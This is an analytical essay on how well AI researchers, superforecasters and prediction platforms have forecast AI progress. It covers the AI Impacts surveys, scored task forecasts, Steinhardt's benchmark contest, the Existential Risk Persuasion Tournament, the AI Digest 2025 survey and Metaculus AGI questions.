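The case for pooling HLMI and FAOL is that readers otherwise choose the date they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. His pooled date of 2073 prevents this selection, but it doesn't correspond to any question the survey asked, and it hides the survey's most informative result, that the two wordings produced different dates. If one wording captures researchers' views better, mixing in the other makes the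 estimate worse.

Adamczewski's advice on presentation is more convincing. He wants reports to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, along with the spread of opinion. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. The charts in earlier papers had a narrow band around the average curve that showed only how precisely the survey measured the average. A casual reader could mistake this band for the range of opinion, but it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. Adamczewski concedes that, because wording affects the answers so strongly, a purist might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable".

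### Six years of standstill, then a sudden drop

Between the summer of 2016 and the summer of 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier, although DeepMind released AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI released GPT-3 in that period. Over the next fourteen months, the date moved 13 years earlier.

The standstill between 2016 and 2022 is a little less strange because six years without HLMI should have pushed the 50% date later. Linear interpolation through the 2016 respondents' 10% and 50% dates puts about 7% of the probability before 2022. If they had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived by then, spreading that 7% over the remaining years would move their 50% date from 2061 to about 2064. The 2022 respondents gave 2060, so they had moved perhaps four years toward the present. The same calculation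 for 2023 gives a date between 2064 and 2065, but the 2023 respondents gave 2047.

Researchers may also have expected roughly the progress they got, in which case they had no reason to change their forecast. That is hard to reconcile with the FAOL date, which moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the field was producing some of its most impressive results to that point. FAOL dates are noisy, since small changes in probability move them a long way, but a date 28 years later isn't a sign that researchers took these results as evidence of faster progress.

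Respondents also became less likely to say that progress in their own area was speeding up. In 2016, 67% said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first. By 2022, 56% did, and the share who said the first half had been faster had risen from 10% to 18%. Many areas of AI had gained little from large language models by then, so researchers in them could reasonably have thought that progress was slowing.

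The 2022 respondents did recognize the importance of computing power. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that the price of hardware had fallen 5-fold over a period in which it actually fell 20-fold. The median respondent thought this would have reduced AI progress by 60%, while halving the number of researchers over the past decade would have reduced it by only 25%. Respondents therefore attributed much of the progress to computing power, which was easy to forecast and still growing, but this hadn't brought their date for HLMI much closer.

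Surveying researchers from more venues didn't cause the drop in 2023. AI Impacts covered six venues that year, up from two in the earlier survey. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

The mix of researchers within the same two conferences could also have changed. In every survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016 the Asian group put the 50% date 30 years away, and the North American group put it 74 years away. If that 44-year gap had persisted, the Asian group's share of the sample would have had to grow by about 30 percentage points to bring the average forward by 13 years. Nothing suggests that it grew that much between 2022 and 2023.

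Response rates were also similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. More people abandoned the 2022 survey partway through (27%, compared with 5% in 2023), but in both years over 90% of the people who saw a given question answered it.

The best test would survey the same people each time. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, with such comparisons in mind. The 13-year drop, however, comes from comparing two new samples, which were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people who named years, using a test that leaves out the most extreme answers. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would occur about once in 10,000 tries, and one as large as that for FAOL about once in 190.

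The wording was almost unchanged and the samples were similar, so most of the drop must reflect a real change of opinion. It appeared in the dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and among respondents who gave probabilities as well as those who named years. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37. In the same surveys, researchers revised their forecasts for nearer-term single tasks, such as folding laundry, far less, moving them only one year earlier on average.

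It's harder to say whether the researchers revised their forecasts too late. GPT-3 had been public for two years when the 2022 survey began, and ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey closed, was mainly a more usable version of a similar model. That suggests part of the 2023 revision was overdue. But GPT-4 was new and much better, and a forecaster who had weighed all the evidence correctly in 2022 could still have changed their forecast a lot because of it. Both models came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the survey results can't separate their effects.

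### After 2023

Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal in October 2025, two years after collecting the answers. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey of experts. The answers were by then two and a half years old and predated every reasoning model, including o1, as well as AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader could easily mistake 2047 for researchers' view in 2026, although the survey preceded most of the progress that made the question urgent.

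The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, extends the series by a year. Its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. Its respondents answered in 2024, so they too made their forecasts before the results of 2025 and 2026.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The questions differ, so some of the apparent change may come from wording. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show when a researcher expects HLMI. Someone who expects it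 in 2060 might still want a slowdown because of what AI can already do in a cyberattack, and someone who expects it in 2030 might oppose one for fear that a rival country would continue.

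## Surveys of AI researchers: forecasts for single tasks

In the same surveys, Katja Grace's team asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. These answers test the researchers' forecasting better than their dates for human-level AI do, because AI has since done many of the tasks and many of the dates predicted for them have passed. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered the same 32 tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven.

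Each respondent was asked about only some of the tasks. In 2016, each task went to a few dozen people, and only 24 estimated when AI would beat the best StarCraft players. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. They assigned the tasks at random, so an expert on computer vision might have been asked about poker.

Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were asked to ignore whether any laboratory would want to.

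### Fifteen tasks

The table gives two dates for the 2016 survey because the answers have been combined in two ways. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, as they did for HLMI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander used median answers, apparently from the respondents who named years. The two dates are usually within three years of each other, but for Go they are nine years apart.

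Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 dates on a chart without listing them, so the table shows how the average answer, in years away, changed between 2022 and 2023 among people who named years. About 1.2 years passed between the surveys, so a change of −1.2 means the expected date stayed the same. In the 2023 survey, 33 of the 39 tasks had dates within ten years, including every task in the table except the last.

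| Task | 2016 (Grace) | 2016 (Alexander) | 2022 (Alexander) | Change in years away, 2022 to 2023 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | −1.0 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | −2.5 | 2021 |
| Answer short factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | −1.6 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | −5.0 | 2022 |
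| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | −1.2 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | −2.7 | Probably 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | +0.4 | Arguably 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | +0.5 | No clear case |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they had | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | −1.6 | No clear case |
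| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | −0.7 | No clear case |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | +0.4 | Not yet |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | −3.5 | Arguably 2026 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | −2.6 | Disputed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | −2.9 | 2025 |
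| Solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | First asked in 2023 (after 2047); about 2054 in the 2024 survey | September 2026 |

The first five dates in the last column are Alexander's. The others are judgment calls, and several depend on the exact wording of the task.

### Language and code

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the 2022 survey closed. According to Alexander, three judges ruled that it could do five of the 32 tasks. Respondents had put those five between four and ten years away.

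AI had already done three other tasks when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and by 2021 AI could write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images into classes. The median respondent expected the poker win in 2027 and the other two in 2025. People who are asked how many years a task will take naturally assume that AI can't do it yet, which explains part of the error. But respondents did no better on the five tasks that ChatGPT was about to do, where that assumption was correct.

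The language forecasts were even further off under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible once a rich laboratory could achieve it in less than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2021 a rich laboratory was less than a year from having it. The five tasks were therefore already feasible when the survey opened in June 2022, and the correct forecast was zero years.

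By October 2023 most respondents had presumably seen ChatGPT write essays. Yet their average expected wait for the history essay fell by only 1.2 years, so the expected date didn't move. Some may have had the task's full wording in mind, which required the essay to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Teachers disagreed about whether ChatGPT's essays deserved high grades. The expected wait for AI to answer questions without a definite answer, such as "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?", fell by five years, which looks much more like a response to ChatGPT.

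### Games and robots

In both 2016 and 2022, the task researchers expected AI to achieve soonest was beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The 2016 forecast was for 2019, but AI still hadn't done it when Alexander wrote in 2023. Researchers also seem to have been too optimistic about StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but it received data directly from the game instead of from the screen, and it didn't beat the very best players at least half the time.

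These misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem, because respondents were forecasting what a rich laboratory could do if it tried. DeepMind largely moved on from StarCraft after 2019, and no leading laboratory has put serious effort into Angry Birds, so the forecast dates may have been right even though nobody demonstrated the result. The same applies to Go. The task was to win after about 50,000 practice games, whereas AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million, and few companies have a reason to limit a program's practice that strictly.

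People disagree about whether AI has achieved the Atari task. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark, but the task was worded as "all Atari games", and Atari released several hundred. Alexander listed the task as undone in 2023.

Several robots now fold laundry, but no public demonstration clearly matches the speed of an ordinary shop worker on ordinary clothes. The 2016 forecast was therefore at least four years too early. Lack of effort can't explain the failure, since companies have spent billions of dollars on robots. The date that Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey forecast for LEGO has also passed, and no general-purpose robot can build whatever set it is given.

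Although researchers expected too much of robots' manual skills, they were too pessimistic about running. The 2022 respondents forecast 2032 as the year a robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km. In April 2026, according to press reports, a humanoid robot built by the Chinese company Honor ran Beijing's half marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with a human road record of 12:49. It didn't race the fastest runners over 5 km, so the task arguably hasn't been done, but it is plainly feasible.

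### A famous unsolved problem

The largest error in any of the surveys was on a task that Grace's team added in 2023. The team asked respondents when AI, given several "long-standing unsolved problems" such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could "solve one without more input from humans".

On the chart of the 2023 results, this task comes just after HLMI, which researchers expected by 2047. As a group, they thought machines would probably do every human task better and more cheaply before solving such a problem. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions and no human worker can solve a Millennium problem on demand. But they show how hard researchers thought the task was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers in December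 2024 was about 2054.

A median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. Adamczewski found that the 2023 answers on human-level AI varied very widely. If forecasts for mathematics varied as much, some respondents must have thought AI had a fair chance of succeeding in the 2020s.

OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem on September 5, 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes how in *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026). OpenAI had heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so it set groups of AI agents to work on all the remaining ones. The agents could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message one another. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved every agent to Navier-Stokes, eventually running about 10,000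 at once.

About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that a smoothly driven fluid, starting from rest, can reach infinite speed at a point in finite time. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean. Sam Altman put the cost at roughly $10 million.

The median date was 28 years too late. A typical respondent who assumed a constant yearly chance, reaching 50% after 30 years, would have given the first 21 months a chance of about 4%. Todd, who follows AI closely and expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a similar problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

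The question was about what a laboratory could do, and by that standard the task became feasible in about September 2025, only nine months after the survey. People did step in, since OpenAI's staff chose where to send the agents after the Euler result, but OpenAI could have left them on Navier-Stokes from the start. The forecast was wrong even without the proof of the Riemann hypothesis later that autumn, which fits the question's wording less well because, as Williams reported, an Anthropic mathematician produced it with Claude.

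The other mathematical forecasts from 2016 were nearly as distant. Grace and colleagues' survey gave 2050 as the date for AI matching the best human entrants in the Putnam contest. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. The survey's date for AI routinely proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 2059. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to Todd, but people had posed most of them, and the task also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself.

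### How the published scorings differ

Alexander judged that the 2016 respondents got progress "just right", with six tasks forecast too early and six too late. But by the dates in his table, they forecast six tasks too late and seven or eight too early, depending on whether an error of half a year counts. His table for 2016 also lists two tasks, transcribing speech and rebuilding a filmed scene in 3D, as done, while his table for 2022 lists them as not done.

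His short descriptions change some of the tasks too. He lists laundry as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey asked only for the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. The difference didn't affect his verdict in 2023, because robots met neither standard, but it could once robots improve.

Patrick Levermore scored the same survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He counted ten tasks as done by early that year, while the researchers' answers implied nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, which he considered fairly good, though it is only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. To check whether the forecasts were generally too early or too late, he multiplied all the predicted times by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26, and divided them by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. This suggests the researchers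 had no strong overall bias.

With three more years of evidence, the 2016 forecasts still look reasonable in total. Respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by 2026, so AI should have achieved at least ten. By a fairly generous count, it has achieved 13: translation, transcription, reading aloud, the two image-recognition tasks, Atari, sorting lists, Python, the three kinds of factual question, the essay and poker. A stricter judge might reject Atari and one or two others.

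Writing in 2023, Alexander was much harsher about the 2022 survey. He found that nine tasks had arrived before their median forecast date and none after. But the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so in 2023 a forecast could have turned out too late but not too early. His more damaging finding was that eight of the nine tasks had arrived when respondents gave them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, one would expect about three at most out of 32 tasks to arrive that early.

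Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, similarly argued in *Language Models Surprised Us* (2023), also in *Asterisk*, that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. She urged experts to record forecasts for the next two years. Todd's title makes the broader claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. His evidence, from 2025 and 2026, comes mainly from mathematics, programming and company revenue. He doesn't score the forecasts for laundry or LEGO, where the researchers overestimated AI.

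### Whether later forecasts were better

The later forecasts were less accurate for language and code. Both of Alexander's tables list the same six tasks as achieved in 2022 or 2023. The 2016 median forecasts for these tasks were off by 2.3 years on average and the 2022 medians by 5.9 years, even though the 2022 respondents were six years closer to the events.

Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, no matter when they are asked. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median delay was three years, halfway between that and keeping the original dates. Some delay was reasonable for tasks that AI still hadn't done, such as laundry, but not for poker, whose date moved from 2019 to 2027 after AI had succeeded at it.

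Mathematics is the exception. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Researchers had plainly noticed progress, and the new Putnam date was off by only two years. Their forecast for famous unsolved problems, 2054, didn't reflect this progress.

The 2023 respondents moved 21 of the 32 dates earlier and 11 later. Among people who named years, only seven dates changed by more than chance would easily explain, and all seven moved earlier. These were for tasks that included answering questions without a definite answer, transcription, the 5 km race and writing a bestseller. The corrections mostly went in the right direction but averaged only one year. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and 15 still had later dates than in 2016.

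The researchers were worst at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the actual order. The 2016 forecasts were roughly right about the number of new abilities by 2026, but they put robots folding laundry almost three decades before AI matching the best students in a mathematics contest.

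## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys faced no penalty for being wrong, and many had given the questions little thought beforehand. Forecasting tournaments are designed to fix both problems. The organizers define in advance exactly what will count as the event happening, collect probabilities, and after the deadline publish scores or pay the most accurate forecasters. Most also let forecasters change their answers before the question closes.

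The answer to a forecasting question depends heavily on its written rule. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams, appears in several of these contests. In Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, the answer is the highest score that any eligible model has reached by June 30 of a given year. Developers must not have trained the model specifically on MMLU's data, and they must report the score in a paper or through an official channel, but they don't have to release the model. People who disagree about whether a model understands law can still agree on that score, though it may not be what they most want to know.

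### The Brier score

Tournaments usually score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. On the Brier score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the specialists scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both groups did badly, but the superforecasters did worse by 0.12. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.0074, putting the superforecasters ahead by only 0.007.

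Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance. If they say 20%, their expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, where lower is better. If they say 0% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.20, and if they say 50% to be safe, it rises to 0.25.

Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, because some questions are much easier than others. On one set that people and language models both answered, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

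### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where people earn money for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score that AI models would have reached on each of four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) by June 30 of each of the next four years. The hardest benchmark was MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests that need a written answer. At the time, the best model got 6.9% of them right.

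| June 30 | MATH score forecast in 2021 | Best MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% |
| 2025 | 52% | About 98% |

The last two outcomes are less official than the others. The 2024 figure is the score Google reported that May for its Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 2025 figure is the best score on LLM Stats' *MATH Leaderboard*, 97.9%, by OpenAI's o3-mini. The forecasters expected AI to take four years to get half the problems right, but it took less than one.

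The 2022 miss depended on the question's deadline. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The 2023 miss was even larger and didn't depend on a result published on the last day.

On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% for 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. In July 2022, after that result, Hypermind's median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. There was little left to forecast after that, because the best scores were about 90% by June 2024, roughly what an expert in each subject would score, and about 92% a year later. The 2022 forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Models did slightly better than expected at recognizing actions in videos (75.3% against a forecast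 of 73.0%) and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them (66.6% against 70.4%).

The contest's design may explain part of this. Prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, for a forecast of MATH performance in 2026. They could give any range, and the score Minerva reached in 2022 was still at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

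The forecasters also had expert support for their pessimism. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" stated that making models larger was not solving the benchmark and that new methods would probably be necessary. Steinhardt, whose group had released the benchmark, thought in 2021 that the crowd was too optimistic.

Steinhardt then began making his own forecasts. In July 2022 he listed the ways models might improve over the next year, estimated how many points each would add to their benchmark scores, and published the result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. He had missed one source of progress, which was that newer models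 would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

Even this contest required some judgment about the rules. The paper that reported the 2023 record on MATH also described a technique that raised the score by about ten more points, but that technique used training data that the rules excluded. The organizers also disqualified answers that a model reached by running code, because many contest problems are easy for anyone who can test a thousand possibilities by computer. Someone who wanted to know what AI could do in practice would have counted both kinds of result.

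### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest contest to compare skilled forecasters with subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, because people competing for a single prize pool have a reason to keep good arguments to themselves.

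No one can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the others will say and earn more the closer they get. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters did better under this method only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

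| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Chance given to the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| Chance given to the result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

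AI reached all four of the results in the upper rows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the tournament in 2025, the superforecasters had given these results an average chance of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. On each question, the specialists' probability was about two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that is a less fair comparison because it treats the results as independent, when all four followed from the rapid improvement of language models.

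The AGI rows deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Only five AI specialists answered, and the question depended on Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher behind the survey of 2012 and 2013, affirming that AGI exists. Nine specialists gave a date for "advanced AI", which had a four-part test: a system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer a broad range of questions, solve programming problems, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

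The superforecasters' estimates for AGI depended heavily on how it was defined. Those who answered the tournament's question gave AGI a 21% chance by 2050. A follow-up survey soon after the tournament defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world about as much, and the superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar also reports that they gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 to AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year.

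By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to solar power. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

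Specialists may also have done better on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast. The climate results are consistent with this, since specialists and superforecasters both expected too much of green technology and the specialists were further off. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million.

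### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion, despite financial incentives to persuade others. By the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

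They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. This explanation fits the forecasts of those most worried about AI, which were unusually extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another said they had never seen written comment threads change anyone's mind on questions this complicated, and had wanted to arrange calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended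 an effective altruism meetup, and worry about AI is common in that movement. A debate between people who had thought less about the subject might have changed more minds.

The groups did move closer on the question of how much the most expensive AI training run would cost in 2030, but this made the experts' forecast worse. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecast after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The final medians were between $100 million and $180 million, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Cotra predicted at the time that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. Stanford's AI Index later put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at about $191 million, already above the medians for 2030.

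New evidence changed the superforecasters' predictions more than argument did. In the first round, they gave a 5% chance that an AI model would score above 55% on the MATH benchmark in 2024. Minerva scored 50.3% around the time that round ended, and the superforecasters' final forecasts were much higher.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed short-range test so far comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 people. Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later. Most respondents had come through social media and a newsletter, and they were fairly junior. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts survey, using the same definition, had given a 50% chance by 2047. Three quarters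 saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would end extremely badly. Given these views, the group seemed especially likely to overestimate AI progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
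| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench, so later respondents had a much better starting point. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, which attempted five of the seven tasks.

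Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench, reasoning that companies train their models to do well on it and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, because various models had between them solved 87% of the problems. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench. Many expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

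The largest error was underestimating revenue. Part of it came from the survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated the survey's other measure of social impact, expecting public concern to quintuple when it rose only slightly.

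The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of weapon, but a model could also qualify for the higher weapons rating by giving real help to someone with basic training. AI Digest voided a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

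By contrast, the yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that well-known individual predictions about 2025, made in the previous two years or so, mostly overestimated AI. The review acknowledges that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice, so this finding is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It does suggest that the median forecast of 421 enthusiasts is a better guide than the forecasts of the boldest among them.

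Cotra came third in the survey, but a forecast she made in January 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had predicted the length of software task that AI would successfully complete 50% of the time by the end of the year.

### Metaculus and the date of AGI

On Metaculus, anyone can forecast when AGI will arrive and change their forecast at any time, so the median responds to news much faster than a survey does. Each of the platform's two main AGI questions requires a single system to pass every part of a four-part test.

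The "weak" question requires a system to pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, and place in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT. It must also explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The "strong" question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to identify the machine. It must also average 90% on MMLU, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car by following the instructions.

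In 2020 the median date for strong AGI was around 2070. By October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, it was 2040, and the median for weak AGI was 2028. Teams in the persuasion tournament noticed at the time that the strong AGI date had moved 15 years earlier within months, and attributed the change to new language and image models. The strong AGI median had reached 2031 by early 2025, but by February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

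The forecast moved later during a year in which AI reached Olympiad gold, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make that change look badly timed. But a forecaster could have been right about mathematics and still moved the date later, because Metaculus's test also requires assembling a model car, so a system could settle the Navier-Stokes problem and still fail. No general-purpose robot can yet build whatever LEGO set it is given, and the model car, a Ferrari with hundreds of small parts, is harder.

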